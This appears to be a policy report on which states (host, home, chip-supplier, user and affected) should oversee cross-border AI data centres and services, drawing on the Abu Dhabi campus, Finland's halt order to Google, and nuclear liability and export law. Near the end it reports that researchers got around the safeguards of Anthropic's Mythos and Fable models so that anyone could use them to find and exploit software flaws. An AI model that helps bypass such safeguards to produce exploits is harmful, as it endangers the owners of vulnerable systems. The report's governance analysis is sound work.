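# Which states should oversee cross-border AI infrastructure and AI services

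## The states connected to an AI facility or service, and what oversight consists of

AI runs in data centres, which are industrial buildings that house specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. A company can build a data centre in a foreign country, fill it with chips that need a third country's export licence, and use it to serve customers in dozens more. Governments already regulate parts of this chain separately, but no treaty settles which of them should oversee what. Governments faced a similar question over nuclear power stations near borders, and much of the argument about AI uses ideas from the answers they reached.

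### What there is to oversee

*The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026) describes "hyperscale" data centres as facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts continuously and hold tens of thousands of servers. Some draw over 200 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized city. A local authority can visit such a facility, measure its water use and refuse it a grid connection, but it cannot learn from any of this what the servers are computing.

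Server operators rent out their machines' computing capacity, also called compute, to customers who may be on another continent. The owner of the building, the operator of the servers and the customer can therefore be three companies under three legal systems.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. This makes it hard to regulate by location. A developer can train a model in one country and run copies in five others, and closing the data centre where it was trained leaves those copies intact.

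Users reach AI infrastructure through a service, such as a chatbot, or through an agent, which is a system that carries out tasks on its own, like writing software or operating other computers. Both cross borders as ordinary network traffic, so an agent can do damage on a computer in a country where its developer has no office or customers.

### Five kinds of state

The host state is the state where the data centre is located. The home state is where the company that develops or operates the AI system is based. The supplier state is the one whose export licences govern the chips or technology in the data centre; a seller needs an export licence before sending controlled goods to a foreign buyer. A state of use is any state where a company offers the service to users. An affected state is one that suffers harm, or is likely to, from an activity in another country.

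One government can hold several of these positions. If an American company trains a model in Texas on American-designed chips and sells access to Americans, the United States is the host, home, supplier and state of use, so the question of who oversees the work hardly arises. It does arise when different governments hold these positions, as in Abu Dhabi.

### The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the presidents of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States attended the unveiling of a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest outside the United States. A week later six companies announced the first part of the campus: the Emirati AI company G42, the American companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and SoftBank of Japan (*Global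 tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'*, Mohamed bin Zayed's website, 2025).

People often confuse the UAE-US AI Campus with Stargate UAE, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out. The campus is the master plan, and Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster. Everything beyond that phase is still only planned. At full load, the first phase alone would use almost three times as much electricity as all the data centres in the UAE use today.

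An executive of the data-centre company Khazna said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that builders had enclosed two halls of 100 megawatts each by August 2026. Their combined capacity matches the 200 megawatts that most accounts expect in 2026. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 megawatts for the same year, which looks like an outlier.

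In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and by September officials were revising the plan for the campus, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering putting some of them underground. The first phase, near Al Dhafra Air Base, was to go ahead roughly as designed, and G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Dispersal would not change the host state, but any future inspector would have many more sites to visit.

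G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, whose investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. According to Verdict, G42 builds the first cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle manage its operations. The two governments reserve the computing capacity for the big American cloud companies and other cloud providers that win approval.

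The UAE is the host state. The home state is the United States for OpenAI's models and the UAE for the company that builds the halls. The supplier state is the United States, whose licences govern the Nvidia chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could also count as supplier states, since a Taiwanese company makes most of the world's top AI chips and a Dutch one has a monopoly on the machines that print the finest circuits, as Heyes notes, but American export controls determine what reaches Abu Dhabi.

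The campus could have many states of use. The Commerce Department expects it to serve everyone within 3,200 kilometres, nearly half of the world's population, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives a similar estimate. The UAE is also a state of use. Its national oil company, ADNOC, has agreed to use OpenAI's models on chips inside the country, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026).

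A different country can hold each of the five positions. Suppose a French developer rents capacity on the campus through an approved cloud provider and sells an agent to businesses in Egypt, and the agent then wrecks a hospital's network in Brazil. The UAE is the host state, France the home state, the United States the supplier state, Egypt the state of use and Brazil the affected state. Every step in this hypothetical case except the accident is ordinary commerce.

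The states holding these positions can also change without the servers moving. Under the US rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, July 2026), G42's licence-free access to advanced chips lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the company becomes a US company or the US government renews its approval. Export-control experts interviewed for *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) could not tell whether becoming a US company means incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake, or something in between, such as a separate board for the sensitive parts of the business.

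### The rights that make up oversight

"Oversight" sounds like a single power that a state either has or lacks. In practice it is a bundle of separate entitlements, and most disputes concern one or two of them:

- Information: the state regularly receives data about a facility or service, such as who is using the chips.
- Notification: someone must tell the state about a particular event, for instance a plan to build or an accident.
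- Consultation: the state may comment before a decision, and the deciding government must consider the comments but remains free to go ahead.
- Inspection: officials may enter the site, examine equipment and records, or test a model.
- Licensing: the activity needs the state's permission, and the state may attach conditions.
- Stopping: the state may order an activity to end after it has begun.
- Hearing claims: the state's courts may decide who must pay for harm.

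A veto is a right to prevent an activity by withholding consent. Consultation, however long and sincere, does not include that right, and the difference matters later in this report.

Each right can go to a different state. Inspectors often have no power to stop what they inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but its inspectors cannot shut a reactor down. Rights can also apply to different layers, such as the building, the chips or the model. A state that licenses the building does not automatically have a say over the model, and refusing further chips does not switch off those already running.

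In Abu Dhabi, oversight powers are split between two states. The UAE decides what gets built on its land, while Washington decides who there may receive advanced chips and also gets information about their use. G42 is piloting what the UAE Embassy calls a Common Operating Picture, a tracking system meant to show American partners in real time which users and workloads are on the American chips in the country. The embassy is promoting the arrangement, so its account may overstate how well the system works. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, described the arrangement as "a voluntary framework". The information may be very useful to Washington, but access to it becomes an oversight right only when G42 is obliged to keep providing it. The embassy mentions no comparable access for the other countries that the campus is meant to serve.

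### The power to make rules, enforce them and judge cases

Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, property and conduct. Lawyers divide it into the powers to make rules, to enforce them and to judge cases in court, and each power has different limits. In the invented case above, Brazil's legislature could pass a law against reckless deployment of AI agents, and a Brazilian court might well agree to hear the hospital's claim, but Brazilian police could not go to Abu Dhabi and seize the logs.

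To make rules about something, a state needs an accepted link to it, and the oldest such link is territory. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), a text from its International Law Commission, notes that states traditionally regulated mostly persons, property and acts within their own borders. Claims to regulate beyond those borders have since become common, partly because people move more and companies operate in many countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the grounds that matter for data centres. A state may regulate conduct on its territory. It may also regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory, which many lawyers list as a separate ground. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Under the protective principle, it may act against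 foreign conduct that threatens its vital interests, such as its security.

Most of the five kinds of state fit one of these grounds fairly easily. Host states can rely on territory and home states on nationality. An affected state can point to effects or, in a grave case, to its vital interests, and a state of use can point to the company's business in its territory. The supplier state fits less easily. It clearly has authority over a chip leaving its ports, but American rules also cover re-export and even transfers within a foreign country, and a claim to authority over a chip already abroad is harder to derive from the traditional grounds.

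Enforcement is much more confined. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, held in 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule of international law permits it. In practice, that usually means the other state must consent. If foreign officers could search and arrest people at will, the local government would no longer be in charge, and the two states' officers might have contradictory orders. American customs officers carry out inspections and enforce US law at a facility in Abu Dhabi because the UAE agreed to this. Court judgments are limited in the same way. If the Brazilian hospital won its case and the developer had no assets in Brazil, the hospital would have to ask courts in France, or wherever the assets were, to honour the judgment.

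States can get around this by acting at home against someone within reach. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China have passed laws that oblige their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it. The order goes to headquarters and the company carries it out abroad, so no officer has to cross a border. This is why G42's nationality matters commercially as well as diplomatically. The company sells "sovereign AI", computing that customers can use while keeping legal and political control over it, and the political scientist Andrew Leber told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise the core pitch".

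Richardson and colleagues tried to measure the extent of this reach. They collected public reports on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and recorded who operated each one. American companies ran 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of total investment. The American share of investment rose to 56 per cent among projects with a reported AI use. Projects run by Chinese companies accounted for 5 per cent of total investment, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes so little.

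The figures are rough. They use money as a proxy for computing capacity, the data collection ended in 2024, before the Abu Dhabi campus was announced, and projects with no identifiable operator make up 36 per cent of the value. Excluding those projects raises the American share to about three-quarters. Either way, even if a government insists on having data centres on its own soil, a foreign government may still be able to give orders to the people who run them.

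A government can have a legal claim over a facility without controlling it. Several governments can have valid claims over the same facility, and the host state may forbid what the home state requires. According to Richardson and colleagues, which government prevails depends on enforcement power, whether the company cooperates, and what the governments have agreed between themselves.

### Five positions on who should oversee

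Proposals for dividing these rights fall into five groups. Home and supplier states are in the same row of the table below because, for the most advanced AI, the United States is often both. Proposals in the last row would give some of the rights to a body that acts for many states.

| Who would oversee | Main right at stake | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The host state | To license, inspect and stop facilities on its own territory | National regulators that license nuclear plants |
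| The home or supplier state | To set conditions on its companies and on the chips it lets out, including after they have left | Export controls, and nuclear supply agreements such as the one between the US and the UAE of 2009 |
| Affected states | To receive notice and be consulted beforehand, given each state's duty to prevent serious harm across its borders | Consultation of neighbouring countries on the environmental impact of nuclear plants |
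| States of use | To set conditions for services on their own market, wherever the provider sits | Data-protection and product-safety rules that bind foreign sellers |
| Several states together, or an international body | To inspect and share information on behalf of all | IAEA safeguards, and joint supervision of cross-border financial firms under one lead authority |

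## The case for the state where the facility stands

The argument for the host state starts with physical access. A data centre needs land, power, cooling and people to run it, and all of these are within reach of the local police and courts. If officials in the host state suspect that something dangerous is running there, they can get a warrant, copy the logs, cut the power and prosecute the managers without asking another government. Every other state needs the host's consent or the company's cooperation, and cooperation can fail. For example, an American operator in Abu Dhabi might refuse an order from Washington or have lost control of the machines to an intruder.

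The host state matters most in an emergency because it can shut down the machines even if the company refuses. A supplier state can only withhold the next shipment of chips, and if a state of use bans the service from its market, the servers will keep working for customers elsewhere. An emergency plan therefore needs the host to force a shutdown.

Fairness also favours oversight by the host state, because people who live near a data centre share their grid and water with it and can be endangered by attacks on it. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit the two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), and warned that recovery would be slow, according to Bloomberg's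 *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, and suggests that they may have been the first to target data centres in a war. The US military runs a version of Anthropic's Claude model on AWS, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

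Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the cloud runs in physical buildings, which drones can hit. Iran was at war with the United States and Israel, but the data centers it attacked were on Emirati and Bahraini soil. A government that may have to defend a site has good reason to want control over what goes into it, including whether a foreign military is among the customers. This is a weaker reason for giving the same government authority over how a model affects people in other countries, who had no say in the decision to build the site.

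### Finland and Google's building sites

In October 2026, Finland used its power as a host state in a routine case. Google's subsidiary Tuike Finland was preparing data-centre sites at Muhos and Kajaani while their environmental impact assessments were still under way. Such an assessment, a study of a project's likely effects, must come before the authorities approve the project. The Finnish Licensing and Supervision Agency (LVV) told the company to stop felling trees, blasting, draining land and building site roads until the assessments were complete. Helsinki Times' *Google ordered to halt data centre works in Finland over environmental concerns* calls the measure both an order and a request. The company had until 23 October to stop, and LVV could consider a conditional fine, payable only if the company disobeyed.

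A Finnish conservation association had complained in September that Google had cleared more than 300 hectares of forest at the Muhos site. The agency reasoned that an assessment should compare alternatives and find ways to limit harm, and that there is less left to compare once the trees and topsoil have gone. Google said it had acted in good faith under Finland's Forest Act but "did not meet the high standards we set ourselves", and agreed to comply.

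A few weeks before the order, Google had announced plans to invest at least €13 billion in Finland during 2027 and 2028. Qazinform's *Finland orders Google unit to halt work at 2 planned data centers* reports the company's forecast that this would add an average of €3.6 billion a year to national output and more than 37,000 jobs during construction, with the number of jobs falling to about 7,000 once the facilities are running. The agency still ordered the halt. This is some evidence that host states won't approve everything a large investor wants, although Finland risked little, because the agency expected both assessments to finish within the year and allowed planning, measurements and soil surveys to continue in the meantime.

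The agency was also enforcing a law about land, so its staff could see the cleared forest and new roads and did not need to know anything about Google's models. A host state that wanted to stop a training run would need different evidence, and probably a different law.

### What nuclear law leaves to the host

Supporters of host-state oversight can point to nuclear power, where the host state is in charge even though the hazard is greater. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. That state must have a regulator that can license and inspect plants and suspend or revoke their licences. It must also ensure that the licence holder, normally the power company, has prime responsibility for safety. If a plant that existed when the convention took effect falls short and cannot be upgraded, the state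 should plan to close it, but may consider the country's energy needs and the economic cost when deciding how soon.

Each member of the convention reports to the others on how it is meeting its obligations, and the members discuss and ask questions about these reports at meetings held at least every three years. The debates are confidential, and members may withhold information that their own law protects. If members disagree about what the convention requires, they consult at a meeting. The convention gives foreign inspectors no right to enter a plant. Neighbours that an accident could affect are entitled to be consulted about a new plant and to receive information for emergency planning, but the host decides whether to build it.

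The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety is a strong precedent for control by the host state. The states that negotiated it knew that a badly run plant could harm other countries, because the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had sent radioactive fallout across much of Europe eight years earlier. They still chose national licensing with peer review over an international safety inspectorate.

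But the convention also requires the host's regulator to be effectively separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Governments included this rule because a ministry that wants the electricity is a poor judge of whether the reactor is safe. Abu Dhabi would have trouble meeting an equivalent rule for AI, since the UAE's national security adviser controls G42. Finland would find it easier. Any argument for host control based on the nuclear model should include this condition.

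### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Nuclear law also gives the host state's courts a special role after an accident. Under the Paris and Vienna Conventions of the 1960s, and the later agreements that amended and extended them, claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. For an accident at a plant, that is the host state. Victims can claim only against the plant's operator, a rule lawyers call channelling. The operator is strictly liable, meaning it must pay even if it did nothing wrong, and it must carry insurance or other financial security.

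In return, the operator usually gets a limit on what it owes. The treaties set a floor beneath that limit, so that a state cannot protect its industry by capping claims at almost nothing. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a factsheet from the nuclear transport industry's institute, lists the floors:

| Treaty | Lowest cap a state may set for a nuclear plant |
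|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (1963) | $5 million, at the dollar's gold value in 1963 |
| Revised Vienna Convention (1997) | 300 million special drawing rights, or about $420 million |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation (1997) | 300 million special drawing rights, or about $420 million |
| Paris Convention, as amended from 2022 | €700 million |

Special drawing rights are the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth about $1.40 each in April 2026. A few countries, including Germany, Japan and Switzerland, set no cap.

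Most members of the Paris Convention also belong to a supplementary treaty that adds public money. The operator covers the first €700 million, the host state provides the next €500 million and the members together contribute another €300 million, for a total of €1.5 billion. This was a sharp increase, as OECD NEA's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021) notes, but it is still small compared with the compensation paid after a real disaster. By late 2025, people evacuated after the Fukushima accident in Japan had received more than 11 trillion yen (World Nuclear Association, *Liability for Nuclear Damage*), which is dozens of times the European total.

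How well this arrangement serves victims depends on who they are and how many others there are. *Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, by INLEX, an expert group that advises the IAEA on nuclear liability, compares a victim's position with and without the treaties. Under the treaties, a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or work out which of several companies was to blame. The operator has insurance, a state that owns the plant cannot claim immunity from the lawsuit, and a judgment from the host's court is valid in every other member state. Without the treaties, the victim may be able to sue in a local court, and to sue the reactor's builder as well as its operator.

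INLEX concedes that an individual would at first sight prefer the second position. It defends the treaties by pointing to large accidents, where a limited sum must be divided among thousands of people in several countries. If everyone can sue wherever they like, the first to sue are paid in full, leaving little for the rest. A single court can divide the money among all the claimants, much as in a bankruptcy.

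The World Nuclear Association adds that using the courts of the country where the accident happened saves victims from travelling far. This is true for people who live near the plant, but a farmer across the border has to sue abroad, possibly in another language, in the courts of the state that licensed the reactor. The treaties forbid discrimination by nationality or residence, which helps with the size of the award, but the farmer still has to travel.

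Another gap in the nuclear rules, directly relevant to the Gulf, is that operators do not have to pay for damage caused by armed conflict. If governments copied these rules for data centres without changing this one, nobody harmed by a strike on a data centre could claim from its operator.

All of this works only between states that have joined the same treaty, or treaties linked by a further agreement. Foreign victims of Chernobyl had no such treaty to rely on. Within days of the accident, international lawyers said other countries had little prospect of recovering damages (*Los Angeles Times' Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*). The Soviet Union had not joined the treaties behind earlier settlements for cross-border pollution and had never accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the World Court, so nobody could make it appear there.

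Private claimants did slightly better on one point, because German courts refused to treat the Soviet Union as immune. The courts reasoned that a private company could have produced and sold the electricity just as well. But no treaty obliged Soviet courts to enforce a German judgment, so a farmer who was allowed to sue might still not be paid.

Governments responded by linking the Paris and Vienna treaties in 1988 and raising the compensation amounts in 1997. Russia's parliament ratified its liability treaty only in 2005. Bellona (2005) reported that supporters in Moscow argued that, without the treaty, Russia would receive nothing if a reactor in a neighbouring country failed. China, South Korea, Pakistan, Iran and South Africa all have nuclear power but still belong to none of the main liability treaties. WNTI notes that China, South Korea and South Africa have similar rules in their national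 law, but national law cannot require a foreign court to send claimants elsewhere.

### When a neighbour's court tries to stop the plant

Most people would rather have a right to prevent an accident than a right to compensation after one. The province of Upper Austria tried to obtain a right to prevention. It owned farmland with an agricultural college on it, about 60 kilometres from the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín. In 2001 it asked a court in Linz to order the plant's operator, ČEZ, to end the radiation risk to its land. The order could have required ČEZ to modify the plant or, if that proved impossible, to close it.

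Austrian law lets a landowner demand that a neighbour stop a serious nuisance, but if the nuisance comes from an officially licensed installation, the landowner can claim only money for damage. In 2006 Austria's supreme court held that this exception covered only Austrian licences, because it saw no reason to restrict Austrians' property rights for the benefit of another country's economy. Austrian landowners could therefore still seek to close a Czech power station that was licensed in its own country.

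The European Court of Justice rejected this in *Land Oberösterreich v ČEZ as* (2009). It found that the distinction discriminated by nationality, which Euratom, the European Union's treaty on nuclear energy, did not allow. Austria could not defend the distinction as a way of protecting health either, because Euratom already did that by providing common radiation limits and giving the European Commission access to the facilities that monitor radioactivity. Temelín had undergone a safety review when the Czech Republic applied to join the Union, and the Commission had carried out checks there in 2004 and 2005. Austria could ask for the standards to be revised if it thought them too weak, and it could take the Czech Republic to court if it thought the country was breaking them.

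The case supports requiring foreign courts to respect the host state's licence, but only in limited circumstances. The commentary *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration* treats the central issue as who ultimately decides how much radiation protection is enough, but the ruling depended on two facts. Austria shielded its own licensed installations from the same kind of lawsuit, and both countries had accepted common standards with an outside body checking compliance. The landowners also kept their right to claim damages for actual harm.

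The reasoning in the Czech case is much weaker without common standards, and AI has no worldwide equivalent of Euratom. If a Brazilian court were asked to order a service running in Abu Dhabi to stop, the Emirati licence for the building would give it little reason to hold back, since the licence would not show that anyone had checked the model. The order might have no effect, because the host state would still control the facility. But that control would not give Brazil good reason to trust the host's decision, and the Czech case was about whether a neighbour had such a reason.

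### Carrying the liability rules over to AI

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers whether the nuclear arrangement could work for harm that AI causes across borders. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove negligence, which would be very difficult because even an AI system's developer may not be able to explain why it did what it did. Channelling liability to one party would spare them from having to work out how far the model developer, the cloud company and the business using the model were each at fault. The same layers of cover could also apply, with private insurance paying first, a national fund next and a group of states last.

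The difficulty is choosing who should receive the claims. A nuclear plant has one operator, usually a large one, that holds the licence and controls the hazard. AI has no obvious counterpart. The business closest to the harm may be a start-up in a poor country that adapted someone else's model and could not pay for a serious accident. Tran thinks finding the right party in such a fragmented industry may be nearly infeasible. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and a minimum cover of €700 million would shut out countries without a developed insurance market. A further objection to using public money is that taxpayers would underwrite a commercial industry while its owners kept the profits.

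If lawmakers copied the nuclear rule literally, they would channel claims to the company that runs the data centre, and the host's courts would hear them. This would be simple but probably wrong, because the company may have rented out its machines without knowing what the customer was doing, and it could do little to prevent an accident beyond vetting customers. Channelling claims to whoever controls the model or the agent would make more sense, but that company may be in another country, which would remove the main reason for using the host's courts.

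The place of an AI accident is also uncertain, whereas radiation escapes from a particular building. If an AI agent running in Abu Dhabi wrecks a hospital's network in Brazil, a lawyer could say that the accident happened at the servers or at the hospital. The nuclear rule would send every claim to the country where the accident happened, so each side would have good reason to dispute the location. The hospital's patients, staff and damaged computers are all in Brazil, as is most of the evidence of the harm to them, though the host state has the logs.

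### What the host cannot see

A nuclear regulator is in the same place as the hazard it oversees. Its inspectors can learn most of what they need to know by measuring radiation, testing the cooling pumps and reading the control-room records. But inspectors cannot tell from visiting a data centre whether its machines are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions for an airline.

A host could solve part of this problem by requiring operators to record who rents large amounts of computing capacity and for what purpose, and to open those records to its officials. It can imprison a manager who lies to them, so it is better able to get honest answers than any foreign government. It would also need experts who can judge those answers. Few governments have many, and in a small country that hosts a large campus, most of the experts on the site could work for the tenant.

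Unlike a reactor, a model can have copies in other countries. The host state's power to stop the machines is therefore very effective against a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, but much less effective against a finished model.

The host collects the investment, jobs and taxes, while the people a model harms may live anywhere. A badly run reactor usually harms the host's own citizens first, so even a selfish government has a strong reason to be careful, but those citizens might be a tiny fraction of the people AI puts at risk. The host will pay attention to a data centre's local effects, such as its use of water and power, but it faces no similar domestic pressure to prevent harm abroad. A company that dislikes one host's conditions can also threaten to build in another country. Finland's regulator was protecting Finnish forests, and nobody has yet seen a host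 halt a profitable facility to protect foreigners from the software inside it.

### Hosts that give jurisdiction away

Some host states do not want to oversee the facilities on their territory. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of its most important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg because it worried that an invasion or a cyberattack might destroy the originals. Luxembourg agreed to treat the premises much like an embassy, so its officials may not enter without Estonia's permission or seize what is there. People call the arrangement a data embassy, but its protection comes from the agreement rather than from the general law on diplomatic missions.

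Saudi Arabia has proposed to make a business of hosting foreign customers' data under foreign law. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub. A private hub would be a data centre used only by a foreign government and governed by that government's law, roughly like Estonia's data embassy. In an extended hub, a company would run the data centre under the law of a foreign state that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia. A virtual hub, the least like an embassy, would be run by an ordinary provider whose customers could have their data governed by the law of an approved foreign state. That state's courts could issue orders about the data with Saudi help.

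A bank or a ministry might want Saudi Arabia's cheap energy but not want Saudi police to have access to its files. By giving up some authority, the host state can attract business that would otherwise go elsewhere.

These arrangements are consistent with the case for the host, since Luxembourg could promise not to enter only because it had the right to enter. But they also show that the rights in the bundle can be separated by agreement, and that a host may trade away the ones that outsiders most need it to use. Estonia's databases are a mild case, because a backup of a land register is unlikely to hurt anyone in a third country. An extended hub that trains frontier models would be different. The guest state would have legal authority but no police at the site, and Saudi Arabia, which does have police there, would have promised not to interfere. If a model there began attacking networks in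 Kenya, Kenya would have to persuade two governments, and each could refer it to the other.

A sensible agreement would let the host state keep at least the power to enter a facility in an emergency and to cut its electricity when it threatens serious harm, whatever other powers the host gave up. Customers worried about confidentiality could accept this if the host's officials could stop the machines without reading the data on them. The agreement could also require the guest state to inspect the facility, so that keeping data private from the host did not leave the facility without oversight.

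### Data centres with no host

The case for oversight by the host state doesn't apply to a facility in orbit, which has no host state. Companies have begun to test computing there. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip designed for AI data centres. The legal position is already fairly clear. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. States must also authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space.

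A second treaty, from 1972, makes the launching state liable without proof of fault for damage that its space object causes on the ground. After radioactive pieces of a Soviet Cosmos satellite fell on northern Canada in 1978, Canada reached a settlement with the Soviet Union. The drafters had falling debris in mind, so it is at best arguable that the treaty would cover a hospital network wrecked by an AI agent running on an orbiting server.

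At sea, jurisdiction depends on the distance from the coast and the type of structure. A barge moored in a harbour is under the coastal state's authority, much like a building on the quay. Farther out, in a zone reaching up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, the coastal state has jurisdiction over fixed installations built for economic purposes but far less over a passing ship. On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and shipowners have long chosen flags for low fees and light rules. The owner of a floating data centre could therefore change which state oversees it by moving it. Nuclear law also has a gap here, because the Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only plants on land, and Russia has operated a floating one since 2020.

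A state that has legal authority over a facility only through a flag or registration lacks the practical advantages of a host state. Its officials do not live nearby, its grid does not supply the power, and its citizens do not bear the local risks. No inspector can visit a data centre in orbit, but the customers' data still has to reach antennas on the ground, and police in the country where those antennas stand can find them.

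## The case for the state of the developer or chip supplier

The company that developed a model can usually stop every copy of it, because customers reach the model through the company's service and only the company and its cloud partners hold the weights. A host state can stop only the copies that run on its own territory. The company's engineers also know more than anyone else about how the model behaves. Most of them work in the company's home state, whose government can question them, demand their records and prosecute their employer. A foreign inspector who found something odd on a server in Abu Dhabi would probably have to ask the same engineers to explain it.

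The supplier state's claim rests on its control over chips. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. Anyone who wants to build a leading data centre therefore needs American approval, and needs it again to expand or replace old chips. This lets the US government make chip sales conditional on who the data centre's customers are and what records its operator keeps.

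This is mostly a case for American oversight, because the United States is so often home to both the developer and the chip supplier. American officials usually justify their controls by US national security and foreign policy rather than as a service to the world, so the case holds for other countries only to the extent that those US interests overlap with their own safety.

### Conditions that follow nuclear material abroad

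As a supplier, the United States has overseen nuclear trade for decades through "123 agreements", named after a section of its Atomic Energy Act of 1954. American companies may not export a reactor or its fuel until their government has such an agreement with the buyer's government. Congress tightened the terms in 1978, four years after India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

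The buyer promises to use its purchases peacefully and to accept IAEA safeguards. It also needs American consent for three things:

- Enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Low enrichment makes reactor fuel, and high enrichment makes material for bombs.
- Reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel.
- Retransfer, which means passing the material, equipment or technology to a third country.

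These consent rights are vetoes that apply to the material rather than the building. If a power company uses American uranium, the agreement also covers the plutonium that forms in the fuel. It covers plutonium formed from Australian uranium too if the reactor is American. If the buyer tests a nuclear explosive, the United States can demand its goods back.

But the consent rights cover only material with an American connection, so a country that enriched its own uranium in a plant of its own design would not need US permission. The United States closed this gap in its 2009 agreement with the UAE, which gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, whatever the origin of the material.

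Saudi Arabia has obtained easier terms. *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the agreement reached in July would let the country enrich uranium and build reactors with American technology. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to sign the Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors make snap visits to undeclared sites. Non-proliferation groups such as the Arms Control Association criticised the omission. In September, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said a separate arrangement would give his inspectors very similar powers over the sensitive activities, but he did not elaborate.

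Saudi Arabia and the UAE got different terms on uranium enrichment because they struck different bargains with the United States, not because enrichment is safer in Saudi Arabia. One bargain can also affect another, since the UAE's agreement allows it to seek new terms if the United States treats another country in the Middle East more favourably.

A supplier's bargaining power also depends on who else is selling. After the 1978 law, the United States stopped fuelling the American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, because India would not open all its nuclear sites to inspection. France took over the supply in 1982, and the reactors kept running.

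The closest AI equivalent of a consent right over plutonium would be a consent right over models that foreign companies train on American chips. The United States nearly claimed such a right in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. The framework required a licence for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private, and a companion provision extended this requirement to weights produced abroad with American chips. The Trump administration never enforced the framework. It formally rescinded the framework, including both provisions, in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The United States still sets conditions on the chips but has no general rule extending those conditions to models trained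 on them.

### The order that shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The United States used its power over a developer directly on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

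According to press reports cited in an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026), another American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. With this method, anyone could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Ten days before the letter, according to the same analysis, the president had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between the government and developers on new models.

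Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The shutdown was public by the next day (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first. The government lifted the order on Anthropic on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

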